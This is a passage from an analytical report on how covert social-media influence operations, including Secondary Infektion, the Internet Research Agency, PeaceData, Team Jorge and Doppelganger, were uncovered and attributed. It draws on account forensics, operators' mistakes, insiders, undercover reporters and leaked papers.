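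After following several such chains, the researchers noticed that they kept finding accounts that had posted one article on the day they were created and were never used again. The operators probably did this for safety, since an account with no history reveals little about its owner, but it became one of the most common clues to the operation.

On 21 October 2019, a Reddit user called "gregoratior" posted documents from trade talks between Britain and the United States. Hardly anyone noticed, even after a Twitter account of the same name tagged politicians and journalists. On 27 November, about two weeks before the December general election in Britain, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn presented the documents at a press conference. The documents were genuine, unlike nearly everything else the operation had published.

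Five days later Graphika and Reuters reported that the documents had spread in a way that resembled Secondary Infektion. On 6 December Reddit banned 61 accounts. Reddit had combined its own evidence of coordination with indicators from law enforcement, then used the accounts it knew about to find others, according to Threatpost's *Reddit Says Influence Campaign is Behind Leaked U.S.-U.K. Trade Documents*.

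Reddit left the 61 banned accounts visible, which let outsiders search further. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*, found that 38 of them had no connection with the trade documents or with any forgery already exposed. Those 38 accounts led him to 44 more stories, going back to October 2016.

Cardiff University's *'Perception Infections'* (2020) analysed the same 61 accounts. Most were single-use accounts, which made their last post an average of 56 minutes after they were created. Most of the accounts were created on a weekday, usually before noon GMT. Reddit's volunteer moderators had been removing the operation's posts for years without knowing what it was, and had deleted 78 of the 180. The list includes an "EllisonRedfall", created on the same day as the FunnyJunk account of that name.

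"Gregoratior", the account that originally leaked the documents, did not fit the pattern. It was created in May 2017, did nothing for more than two years, and then behaved like an ordinary user for a few days before posting them. An investigator who searched only for single-use accounts would have missed it. Nimmo later wrote in his guide that the accounts spreading the leak "exactly matched" the operation's signature. That is true of "Ostermaxnn", a new account that reposted the documents two days later, but Cardiff's data does not support it for "gregoratior".

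In June 2020, Graphika published its full study after about six months of further searching. Nimmo and colleagues kept only items that shared a distinctive set of features, including short-lived accounts, forged documents, the same combinations of websites and the same errors in English. They expected the resulting collection to be incomplete but reliable.

The researchers describe the operation as strikingly consistent, but they found most of it by looking for consistent features, so their collection would miss anything the same operators did in a different style. Free Russia Forum's *The Russian Disinfo Operation You Never Heard About* (2020) also mentions a "digital fingerprint" that let Graphika link many more posts to the operation. Outsiders cannot assess this clue because Graphika would not say what it was.

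Facebook was the first to attribute the operation to Russia, based on technical signals that it did not publish. Nimmo and colleagues added that the operation started attacking Turkey about a week after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, and that its English had mistakes typical of Russian speakers. They also found that four early personas, who supposedly lived in different places in Europe and the United States, all tweeted mostly from Monday to Friday, at hours that fit a morning shift in Moscow.

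None of this evidence identifies the organisation behind the operation. The two main outside studies aren't fully independent, since Nimmo led both and both started from Facebook's list. Under the coding rule used here, the first signal is "undisclosed" and who ran the operation is "unsettled", although the evidence that it was Russian is strong.

### The pro-Western network of 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American and allied interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, then received part of the data from the two companies and published *Unheard Voice* on 24 August.

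In this case, the outside researchers began with a network that had already been identified. Twitter gave them 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, covering March 2012 to February 2022, and added 24 more accounts the day before publication. OODA Loop's *The Stanford Internet Observatory and Covert Influence Operations* reproduces much of the study, including the researchers' statement that neither Twitter nor Meta had shared the technical details of its investigation. Twitter listed the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, while Meta named only the United States.

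The researchers first read samples of posts and checked profiles to separate the covert accounts from those of the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an openly American programme that was also in Twitter's data. They then collected the 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one of the covert ones, and narrowed these to 13,946 that were closely connected with each other. A computer sorted those into 49 communities. From these, the researchers could see whom the operation was reaching and divide it into campaigns aimed at Iran, Afghanistan, Central Asia and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

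The campaigns had run for almost five years with very little effect. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most popular accounts in Twitter's data belonged to the open programme and declared their connection to the US military. Ordinary users had little reason to complain about an operation that drew so little attention, which may be why the platforms' own teams had to find it.

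The researchers found a few public connections between the covert accounts and the US government. One account that posed as a person in Iraq had earlier claimed to work on behalf of the US military. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described fake personas that shared links to sites whose footers named US Central Command as their sponsor. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory concluded they could not judge the relationship between the open and covert accounts without technical evidence held by the companies.

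In September the Pentagon confirmed that it was reviewing its psychological operations, after the Washington Post reported on the accounts. Its spokesman, Pat Ryder, neither confirmed nor denied that the military had created them and warned against assuming it had, according to Malay Mail (2022). That left open the possibility that another government agency was responsible. Meta went further in its quarterly report that November, describing links to individuals associated with the US military, though this is a narrower claim than saying that the Pentagon ordered the campaign.

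In this case, too, the first signal is "undisclosed". The platforms' account forensics supplied the best evidence of who was responsible. Outsiders contributed a great deal to public understanding of the network, but no one has said that they helped discover it.

### Operators' mistakes

An operational mistake can spare investigators most of this work, but real examples are often less clear-cut than the definition. Some reveal only that a document is fake, and others become meaningful only after someone suspects the account.

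The clearest case in Nimmo's guide is NBeneGroup.com, a website that presented itself as a "Youth Analysis Group". Its public registration record named the Finance Department of the Far Eastern Military District of the Russian Federation, a mistake that let anyone who looked up the record see a probable sponsor. Nimmo gives this as an example of an oddity that can start an investigation, but he doesn't say whether it started this one, so the record may only have confirmed an earlier suspicion.

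Locations are harder to interpret. A Facebook page called "C'est faux – Les fake news du Mali" claimed to be a fact-checking site run by students in Mali. Facebook displays the countries from which people manage a page, and it contradicted this claim by listing Portugal and Senegal. But Malian students can live abroad, and a location is weak evidence of who is paying. The mismatch alone was still a good reason to look more closely, so it counts as forensics under the coding rule.

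In an Instagram operation that came to light in October 2019, the operators posted memes nearly identical to those of the Internet Research Agency but left off the agency's watermarks to hide their identity. Nimmo reasoned that they could only have made these memes from the original images, which suggested that they were the agency itself. This inference holds as long as nobody outside the agency had the originals. The memes were used to identify the sponsor, but Nimmo does not say what first drew attention to the accounts.

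The forged documents of Secondary Infektion contain many obvious mistakes. A letter supposedly from the head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency bore the name "Jan-Olof Lindt", when the real head was Jan-Olof Lind. Another misspelled the name of the Spanish foreign minister who had supposedly signed it. In a fake blog post attributed to the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, the forgers changed the text but left his original headline, which was about Syria. These errors prove that the documents were forged but don't identify the forger, since anyone could have made them. They became evidence of an operation only when researchers found similar letters posted from similar accounts.

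The military footers in the pro-Western network openly disclosed that US Central Command sponsored the sites, though they can look like a mistake by the operators. An honest user could share links to such sites, but these links were suspicious because the people sharing them did not exist. The account that had claimed to work for the US military is stronger evidence, but people often make false claims online. Both clues confirmed a suspicion that the platforms had already acted on.

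The published reports do not show that the mistake came first in any of these cases. This may reflect how researchers write up cases more than how they discover them, since a researcher will naturally present a revealing mistake as proof, whenever it turned up. The number of known mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how many operations were discovered through them.

### When similar methods mislead

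Account forensics can mislead because different people may use the same methods. Later in 2019 DFRLab found forged letters claiming that Latvia would spend €60 million on new cybersecurity units. Single-use Reddit accounts had shared them through an article on a German self-publishing site, a method typical of Secondary Infektion. DFRLab's *Lingering Infektion* nevertheless reported no apparent link between the two operations.

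Graphika seems to have taken a different view. In their 2020 study, Nimmo and colleagues cite this DFRLab article among the discoveries of further Secondary Infektion stories. They may have had extra evidence, such as the fingerprint they would not describe, but they don't explain the change. It remains unsettled whether the Latvian letters belong to the operation.

The British trade documents raised the same problem during an election campaign. DFRLab had published a detailed description of Secondary Infektion's methods in June 2019, so by October anyone could have copied them. Graphika said the similarities were too close for coincidence but could mean either that the operators had returned or that someone was imitating them.

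Reddit's announcement four days later made imitation much less likely, because it tied the leak to accounts dating back to 2017, long before any public description existed to copy. "Gregoratior" dated from 4 May 2017, and two of the single-use accounts joined on 6 and 11 May. An imitator could have bought an old account, but buying one from the same week would be quite a coincidence. However, Reddit kept the decisive evidence private, and the Cardiff researchers point out that it never published its precise grounds.

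Investigators guard against such errors mainly by limiting what they claim. Nimmo gives each account a confidence level of high, moderate or low and records the reasons next to it. He also asks himself how he would prove an accusation if challenged, and does not make it if he has no answer. In one case he could show that a group of websites mostly republished articles from Iranian government sources without credit. He attributed the sites only to pro-Iranian actors, because the copying did not show that the government ran them.

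In the Secondary Infektion study, Nimmo and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own findings. They link a blog called "Black Defense Foundation" to the operation with only moderate confidence. Their evidence is that four of the operation's known personas had shared or reworked the blog's articles, though hardly anyone else had noticed it. They also found that a suspected account of the operation had once tagged @Jenn_Abrams, a famous persona invented by the Internet Research Agency, in a tweet. They recorded this but thought it too weak to connect the two organisations, since anyone can tag a popular account.

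## Employees, hired writers and undercover reporters

Someone who has worked inside an operation can describe what investigators can only infer from its accounts, such as the daily instructions and who gave them. But most people inside know little beyond their own job. The best-documented example is the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. Employees, reporters and hackers had been revealing parts of it for four years before Facebook announced it had removed the agency's accounts.

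### Five years of revelations about one troll farm

| Date | Who revealed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2013 | A job applicant, then two reporters posing as applicants | The office, its departments and its quotas |
| Mid-2014 | Hackers | An English-language project, its budget and some of its accounts |
| Early 2015 | Lyudmila Savchuk, an employee | Written instructions to staff, and video from inside |
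| June 2015 | Adrian Chen, an American journalist | A link between the agency and hoaxes in the United States |
| September–October 2017 | Facebook, Twitter and the Russian news outlet RBC | The size of the American effort and the names of its most effective accounts |
| February 2018 | US prosecutors | Criminal charges against 13 Russians |

The agency registered as a company on 26 July 2013. Natalya Lvova answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" and then described the job on VK, a Russian social network. Each member of the team wrote about 100 political comments a day. A coordinator told her the team had spent the previous day supporting the acting mayor of Moscow and was now attacking his opponent, Alexei Navalny.

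Her post apparently prompted two reporters to apply as well, according to DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls*. Alexandra Garmazhapova worked for the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta and Andrei Soshnikov for the local paper Moy Rayon. The agency photocopied applicants' passports but did not try to check who they were. Garmazhapova's article appeared on 9 September, about six weeks after the company registered.

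The manager who interviewed Garmazhapova told her that the agency wanted to increase visits to a website. Software could have done this, but systems such as the Russian search engine Yandex sometimes banned bots because they acted mechanically, so the agency hired people to avoid automated detection. Three of the people it let in soon wrote about it.

In 2014 a hacker group called Anonymous International gave journalists several hundred emails that it said came from the agency. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* described plans for staff to comment on American news sites and for each person to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. A budget for April 2014 covered 25 employees. BuzzFeed warned that the documents were hard to authenticate, and the supposed project leader denied ever working for the agency.

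Chen used the hacked emails to look for fake accounts and published his findings in the New York Times Magazine in June 2015. One email contained a list of the agency's English-language accounts, so he looked at who interacted with them. He found supposed Americans who had all joined Facebook in the summer of 2014 and seemed to have no real friends. Several used photographs of models and actors.

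Chen followed the same network to "Zoe Foreman", a Twitter account that had spent 11 September 2014 warning people about a fictitious explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. Twitter displayed the software used to post each tweet, and most of the accounts spreading the hoax used a tool called Masss Post. The web domain associated with the tool had once belonged to a Mikhail Burchik, and the hacked documents listed a man of that name as the agency's executive director. Burchik told Chen that he didn't work there, but the email address in the leak matched the one on his own website.

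### Why the early reports had little effect abroad

DFRLab considers it a tragedy that Russian journalists exposed the agency so well while Americans ignored it until January 2017, when US intelligence agencies named it in a report on Russian interference. Language can't fully explain this, because BuzzFeed and the New York Times Magazine had both covered the agency in English. Chen noticed the change of direction before the election. In a December 2015 podcast, quoted in a StopFake article, he said that many of the accounts on his list had turned into "fake conservatives".

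One likely reason is that most of the agency's work concerned Russia. DFRLab cites estimates of 800 to 900 employees, and according to the indictment just over 80 of them worked on American topics. Even in Russia the news was not much of a surprise. When Savchuk's material came out, Global Voices (2015) called the paid commenters "an open secret."

The English-language work also looked too weak to worry about. Much of it was barely coherent, and the agency noted in one of its own reports that American readers assumed pro-Russian comments came from believers or paid writers. The official responsible for emergencies in the Louisiana parish dismissed the chemical plant hoax as a tasteless prank.

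Outsiders also could not measure how many people the agency was reaching. On 6 September 2017 Facebook said it had removed 470 accounts probably run from Russia. It later emerged that they had produced 80,000 posts and reached as many as 126 million Americans, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that tracks foreign interference. Those figures came from data that no reporter had in 2015. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, a study for the US Senate, analysed posts from the platforms' records that the public had never seen together.

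These explanations are inferences, and the last one doesn't fit the timing perfectly, because American attention rose in January 2017, eight months before Facebook released anything. By that January an election had taken place, and a source that American politicians had to take seriously was linking the agency to it. The early reports had established that the troll farm existed, but they gave foreigners little reason to think it mattered to them.

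The coding rule is also hard to apply to this case. Lvova was a genuine applicant who never took the job, so "insider disclosure" is only the nearest code for the first signal. By 2015 an undercover reporter, company records and the hacked emails had all pointed to Yevgeny Prigozhin's holding company, Concord, as the agency's backer, so choosing one of them as the decisive evidence would be partly arbitrary.

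### What Savchuk could prove

Savchuk worked in the agency's Special Projects department, where she ran blogs for three invented people. One was a fortune-teller called Cantadora, whose visions tended to favour Russia. Savchuk copied dozens of documents to her personal email, secretly filmed the office, and gave everything to Soshnikov, the reporter who had got into the agency in 2013.

Her documents included the "technical tasks", the daily lists of points that staff had to make. She also said that after the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered on 27 February 2015, managers moved her whole team to commenting on news sites and told them to suggest that the opposition had killed him. Her evidence of coordination is much stronger than similar posts would be, because it includes the instructions themselves.

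She could not prove who was paying. The employees Chen met didn't know their chief executive's name, and a former employee told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that staff knew only their team leader. The Novaya Gazeta reporter had found better evidence in 2013 by luck. She recognised one of the team leaders as a Concord employee because Prigozhin had once sent the woman to spy on the newspaper.

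Published accounts of Savchuk's story differ in some details. DFRLab dates Soshnikov's article to February 2015 and attributes its documents to a source called "Alexei", without saying whether that was Savchuk. March is more plausible because the article covered the agency's response to Nemtsov's murder and Savchuk told Chen she was still working there in March. Chen writes that Savchuk resigned the day the article was published, while RFE/RL says the agency reportedly fired her.

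Savchuk was also an unusual insider. She had been an environmental activist for years, and both Chen and DFRLab say she infiltrated the agency. She counts as an insider here because she did the work and wasn't a journalist. But she probably joined intending to expose the agency, so her case is little evidence of how often ordinary employees turn against an operation.

### Officials who knew the sponsor

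Officials are more likely than account operators to know who ordered a campaign. When Twitter and Meta removed the pro-Western network in 2022, outside researchers could not establish how responsible the US military was. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) established much more, drawing on interviews with people who had planned, run or opposed a campaign that used some of the same accounts.

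The campaign began in spring 2020. Fake accounts posing as Filipinos disparaged the face masks, test kits and Sinovac vaccine that China was supplying during the COVID-19 pandemic. Other accounts suggested to Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

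Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former officials, contractors and researchers. Former military officials described the Philippine accounts in enough detail for reporters to find at least 300 matching ones on X, formerly Twitter. After Reuters asked about the accounts, X removed them, having concluded from its own data that they were part of a coordinated campaign.

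Reporters also saw an internal X document showing that the company had used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. A senior Defense Department official then acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. The accounts made it harder to dismiss what officials told the reporters. The officials also revealed a dispute inside the government that the accounts alone would not have shown. At least six senior State Department officials had objected to the plan, and the Pentagon had overruled them.

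Facebook had known about the fake accounts since at least the summer of 2020. Its executives told the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily spotted them. The military replied that many served counterterrorism purposes and asked the company to leave them up, and some stayed active. Facebook complained again to the new administration in early 2021, and the White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages that spring. The Washington Post reported on the military's fake accounts in 2022, but the vaccine campaign remained secret until Reuters reported it in June 2024.

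A platform therefore knew about the operation for about four years before the public learned its purpose. A catalogue of takedown notices would miss the private negotiation between the platform and the sponsor, which nobody was obliged to announce.

Being caught did little lasting harm to the main contractor, General Dynamics IT. The Pentagon's review criticised the company for hiding the accounts poorly. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the company got into trouble more for being discovered than for what it had posted. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing such services.

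### A Facebook employee who went looking

Platform employees can see evidence that neither the operation's staff nor outside researchers have. As a data scientist at Facebook, Sophie Zhang worked on fake engagement, such as purchased likes. In her spare time she looked for fake activity that overlapped with politics. Ortutay's *Facebook whistleblower* (2021), an interview for the Associated Press, describes what she found.

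Honduras stood out because it had so much fake activity. Zhang traced it to a troll farm that an employee of the Honduran president was running with little attempt to hide it. She told her manager, the company's threat intelligence team and several others. They agreed that it was bad but not on whose job it was to stop it, and almost a year passed before Facebook acted. She also found evidence of government involvement in Azerbaijan. In India and Ecuador, even with the platform's data, she could show that accounts were coordinated but not who was behind them.

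On her last day at Facebook in 2020, Zhang posted a 7,800-word memo on the company's internal forum, and somebody else leaked it to BuzzFeed News (Willison, 2020). *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (Wong, 2021) reports that the Guardian saw internal documents on more than 30 cases of political manipulation in 25 countries, all of which Facebook's own staff had detected. Facebook did not dispute Zhang's facts, but it rejected her description of its priorities and pointed out that it had removed more than 150 networks.

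Zhang also said that most of Facebook's takedowns in small countries began with outsiders, including opposition groups, charities, reporters and the CIA. In Honduras no outsider was complaining, and she thought that was why nothing happened. Her account seems to conflict with Facebook's notices from 2018 to 2020, which credited outsiders in only a minority of cases, but she was talking only about small countries and giving an impression rather than a count.

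Unlike Savchuk, who exposed an operation, Zhang mainly exposed how slowly a company responded to operations it had already found. Without her disclosure, some of these cases might have appeared later in a takedown notice as successful internal investigations, with no mention of the delay.

### Writers who did not know whom they worked for

By 2020 people linked to the Internet Research Agency were hiring freelance writers without telling them who they were working for. They set up PeaceData, which claimed to be a non-profit news organisation, and gave its supposed editors computer-generated faces. The editors approached writers on Facebook, LinkedIn and the job site Guru, and offered up to $250 an article. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) reports that more than 20 journalists learned the truth on 1 September 2020, when Facebook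 and Twitter announced that they had removed the operation's accounts.

One of them, Laura Walters, had written about Chinese political influence in New Zealand, and a "communications manager" called Alice Schultz had replied that it was hard to believe how totalitarian countries meddled in democracies.

Nimmo, François and colleagues point out in *IRA Again* that native writers make fewer language errors and hide the operation behind real people, but also create "a pool of witnesses". These witnesses had emails, payment records and the names of the fake editors, though none could have named the Internet Research Agency. Some could show that the editors had encouraged them to change the angle of an article or to get it republished in mainstream outlets.

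No published account suggests that any of the writers gave the operation away. Facebook started its investigation after the FBI told it about the network's activity elsewhere on the internet, and the FBI did not disclose how it knew. Six writers told Reuters that they had been unaware of any Russian backing, according to DispatchLIVE's *Duped by Russia, freelance writers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020). One contributor noticed that two editors had "eerily similar" profile pictures and that their emails sometimes left out prepositions, but recalled in CounterPunch (2020) that these clues made sense only after a reporter got in touch.

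The first signal in this case is coded as "government investigation". The evidence of who ran the operation came from account forensics, in which Facebook found links to people involved in the agency's earlier activity. The writers added details afterwards. Their not knowing who was behind the operation protected the sponsor much better than the secrecy rules at the St Petersburg office, where staff at least knew they were posting under false names.

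Other operations linked to Prigozhin had already hired local people. Shapiro and colleagues mention Facebook page managers in Madagascar and Mozambique, and Nimmo, François and colleagues mention Ghanaian activists who wrote posts. The Russian-controlled research centre in Latin America used a similar arrangement. So an operation with a large staff doesn't necessarily have many people who could expose it.

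### Team Jorge

Undercover reporters can get information from people who would never knowingly disclose it. Team Jorge was a group of Israeli contractors that sold hacking, false stories and networks of fake accounts to political clients. In 2018, former employees of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told reporters that Israeli hackers had visited its offices with what looked like politicians' stolen emails. The employees could not identify them, and the firm's director knew the hackers' leader only as "Jorge".

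In July 2022 a Radio France reporter, Frédéric Métézeau, posed as an intermediary for an African client who wanted to delay an election. Gur Meggido of TheMarker and Omer Benjakob of Haaretz, both Israeli publications, joined him. Andrzejewski (2023) describes in *Team Jorge* how they dealt with a series of former intelligence officers and consultants before they reached Jorge. They held three video meetings with the group, then visited its office in Modi'in, Israel, in December.

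Jorge told the reporters that a presidential campaign cost €15 million, though he would accept €6 million for a job with only two months to run. He claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. His claims were not reliable evidence because he was trying to make a sale, so the reporters looked for ones they could check without him.

The reporters asked Jorge to spread a hashtag about the supposed death of Emmanuel, an emu that had become famous online that summer. When his accounts posted it, the reporters could identify them and look for other campaigns in which the same accounts had taken part. Daily Maverick's *Hacks, bots and blackmail* (2023) reports that more than 1,700 Twitter accounts were connected to 21 campaigns. But the test required the reporters to commission a false rumour, and they told the emu's owner only afterwards.

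In another demonstration, Jorge opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, an adviser to the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto, and sent one of Itumbi's contacts a message that read "11". He then deleted it, but mistakenly only from Itumbi's side of the conversation. Reporters found the recipient, who still had the message. This proved that Jorge could control the account, though it did not show that he had influenced the Kenyan election.

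Jorge also showed the reporters a news item he said he had placed on the French channel BFM TV. They sent the clip to the channel's management, which suspended the presenter and began an internal audit. The presenter said he may have been tricked.

The reporters used documents as well as meetings to identify Jorge. In a 2015 email they obtained, Cambridge Analytica's director asked for Jorge's surname, and a colleague answered that Tal Hanan was chief executive of a company called Demoman International. Hanan denied any wrongdoing. The reporters could not establish how clients paid him or, in many cases, who the clients were.

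The evidence in the Team Jorge case is best coded as "undercover reporting", although former Cambridge Analytica employees had supplied an early signal. The reporters' success also depended on Team Jorge being a business. A contractor has to show strangers what it can do before they will pay, just as the Internet Research Agency had to let strangers in before it could hire them. A ministry that runs a campaign with its own trusted staff would give a reporter neither opportunity.

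### Why people talked, and what jobs they held

Conscience played a part in the two best-known disclosures by employees. Savchuk felt queasy about writing abuse of Ukrainians because her former husband and some of her closest acquaintances were Ukrainian. Zhang wrote of having "blood on my hands" because she had sometimes acted too late. But Zhang was already troubled by Russia's use of Facebook in 2016 when she joined, and she told the company then that she wanted to fix it. Neither woman is a clear example of an employee who started without misgivings and later became disillusioned.

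Nobody in these cases appears to have talked for money, which was mostly a reason to take the work or keep quiet. Savchuk earned 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777, which Chen compares with a tenured professor's salary. One PeaceData writer had just lost a hospitality job in the pandemic, and others hoped for a break in journalism. Zhang gave up a severance package so that she could speak freely inside the company.

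Grievance is harder to separate from conscience as a motive for speaking out. Facebook had fired Zhang for underperforming at her official job, and she had spent months trying to get colleagues to care about Honduras. Savchuk sued the agency for employing her without a proper contract and won one rouble. Some of the officials who spoke to Reuters had fought the vaccine campaign and lost. That may be why they talked, but Reuters does not say so, and other sources had helped to run the campaign.

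Sometimes a person who agrees to talk is still serving the operation. Through the hacked emails, Chen found Katarina Aistova, a former member of the agency's English-language team. She brought a man to the interview and introduced him as her brother, but he was a well-known neo-Nazi. The day after Chen left Russia, a news site based in the agency's old building published photographs of the meeting and accused Chen of seeking the man's help with a provocation against Russia. Chen's other evidence did not depend on Aistova, but the episode is a good reason to check an insider's account even when the insider seems credible.

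People's jobs largely determined what they could reveal. Commenters and freelance writers could describe the work but not the sponsor. Government officials knew the sponsor, but spoke anonymously and years later. Some managers also talked. Hanan did so because he thought he had found a customer, but Platon Mamatov openly told Chen that he had run his own troll farm in the Urals from 2008 to 2013, with 20 to 40 staff, for Kremlin contacts and regional authorities.

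These cases can't show how likely an employee is to talk, because troll farms where everyone kept quiet are missing from the record. Estimates of the agency's staff range from 400 to 900, and only a handful of them spoke to reporters. Nearly all the people who spoke from inside the agency had done the routine posting and commenting that software would do in a campaign run by AI agents.

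## Leaked papers and court records

The commenters in St Petersburg could not say who was paying them, but someone there had to keep accounts. Contractors write budgets, minutes and progress reports because clients want to know what they are paying for. Outsiders can read these documents only when someone steals them, hands them over or leaves them unprotected, or when investigators with legal powers collect them.

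### How internal papers come out

Hackers released the Internet Research Agency's emails in 2014. In 2025, American researchers revealed papers from the Chinese technology company GoLaxy that a disgruntled employee had probably leaked. Careless storage also exposes files. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) found that anyone could still open some leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm, on the Russian storage service Yandex Drive. An operator who uploads a work report to a chatbot leaves a copy in an AI company's records.

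Government investigators can get papers with a search warrant, but they tend to publish only what a court case needs. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's sworn statement about the Social Design Agency, was meant only to show "probable cause", the degree of suspicion a judge requires before approving a seizure. The FBI had all the agency's papers by 1 June 2024 and made them public in September.

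The legal purpose also determined what the agent wrote about. To seize the operation's web addresses, the FBI had to show that people under American sanctions were leasing them from American companies. It did not have to show that readers believed the propaganda. The affidavit therefore covers payments and control in detail. Agents interviewed an American relative of the firm's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, to confirm that he knew about the sanctions.

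### What outsiders knew about Doppelganger

The Social Design Agency ran much of Doppelganger, the operation that imitated news sites. One of the operation's sites, washingtonpost.pm, looked like the Washington Post and carried a real reporter's name and photograph above an invented article. All the other links led to the real newspaper. Readers arrived through Facebook advertisements and through comments by fake accounts.

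By September 2022, DFRLab, German media and Meta had found parts of the Doppelganger operation's Facebook network. EU DisinfoLab named the operation, and the group's *Doppelganger hub* traces it back to at least February 2022 and links it to the Social Design Agency and a sister company, Structura.

In July 2023 the European Union put both companies and Gambashidze under sanctions, along with ANO Dialog, another Russian organisation. The same month VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, said it had found more than 160 Facebook pages and 600 advertisements since February. So the country, the methods and the contractors' names were public more than a year before any internal papers. The EU also said Russian state bodies had taken part, but outsiders had little evidence of who in the government gave the orders.

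### What the papers added

On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the operation's web addresses, and published the affidavit. Twelve days later, *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) described a separate set of thousands of the agency's files, which an anonymous source had given to the news outlet Delfi Estonia and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

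The most important papers are Gambashidze's notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. They record the opinions and instructions of "SVK", whom the FBI identifies as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. In July 2022 SVK called the task impossible and refused to cover five countries. The meeting decided to concentrate on Germany, reasoning that Germans were "more dependent than the French". Outsiders could see that the operation targeted Germans, but they could not see this reasoning.

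| | Known from outside | Added by the internal papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | State bodies took part, according to the EU | Kiriyenko gave instructions and reacted to proposals |
| Scale | More than 60 imitation websites | A plan for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany |
| Cost | About $105,000 of Facebook advertising in mid-2022 | The price and results of individual advertisements, and translators' invoices |
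| Targets | Mainly Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine and Britain | Plans for voters in six American swing states, and for Mexico and Israel |
| Test of success | Unknown | Poll ratings of 20% for the far-right parties Alternative for Germany and National Rally |

The poll targets show what the sponsor wanted, but they don't measure the agency's work, since a party can gain voters for many reasons. One report puts the agency's output at 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The records that Laine and Morozova describe list eight "commentators" and a bot farm operator, so either software posted nearly all of the comments or the figure is inflated.

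The advertising records are more reliable. Bouchaud and colleagues analysed 480 screenshots of Facebook's results page for advertisers. The advertisements in them appeared at least 15.2 million times in mid-2022, cost about $48,000 and brought at least 74,000 clicks. The researchers applied the average price, $3.22 per thousand views, to advertisements they had collected later, and estimated that the agency had paid Meta about $331,000 after the EU imposed sanctions. That figure assumes prices stayed the same for two years. Their estimate of clicks is less reliable, because the report's summary gives 123,000 and its main text gives 192,000.

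### Checking whether the papers were real

Bouchaud and colleagues first examined the files' metadata, the hidden record of when and where they were created, and found that it fitted what was already known about the agency. They then compared 452 cartoons from the leak with pictures from 6,220 Doppelganger advertisements using perceptual hashing, which gives each picture a fingerprint based on how it looks, so that a new border doesn't prevent a match. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements. About two-thirds had appeared on Facebook within a week of their creation date. One, which showed German taxpayers throwing money into a Ukrainian grave, dated from 14 November 2023 and was in advertisements by 17 November.

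This is good evidence, but a forger could have copied cartoons from the advertisements and given the files false dates. A better test is whether the files contain anything a forger could not have known. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the leak, says in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) that the reporters received it in mid-August 2024. Some of the files also appear among the FBI's exhibits, which were not public at the time, so a forger would have had to guess what the FBI held.

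The overlap would be less impressive if both sets came from the same source. Rid noticed that the leak seemed to lack information about American victims, such as the media companies the firm had imitated. An American intelligence agency might remove such details before passing the files on. He called this informed speculation, and pointed out that the firm's security was so poor that others could have got in.

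In its own checks, the FBI matched file names on at least 27 translation invoices to headlines on the imitation sites. One invoice listed "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the fake Washington Post had run an article with that headline plus the words "like a House of Cards". Records that Meta handed over under a warrant confirmed that the operation had used targeted advertising.

Authentic papers can still contain false claims. The agency's staff sometimes took credit when American politicians repeated their themes, but Rid concluded that these claims were not proof because the staff offered so little evidence. Many of the themes had started in genuine American debates.

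Two reports from a second leak, which Delfi Estonia obtained in 2026, are a useful comparison. In September 2025, vandals left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a "Report on Operation Pig's Head" that includes unpublished photographs of the heads taken before the vandals delivered them, which someone who had only read about the attack could not have had.

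The other report covers a fake news video claiming that the Ukrainian president had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. The report's metadata shows that it was created on 9 June 2025, five days after the video appeared online. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) treats the report as a link between the agency and the hoax, which is reasonable given the agency's other work. But a contractor could have written most of such a report about somebody else's hoax. RFE/RL also could not verify the report's estimate that the story might have reached 86 million views.

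The second leak also contained a plan to vandalise a statue of Charles de Gaulle in Paris. The planners expected the police to catch the vandals, and specified that the vandals must believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity. If the attack had gone ahead, even honest confessions would have named the wrong sponsor, and only the agency's own papers could have identified the real one.

### Exposure as a selling point

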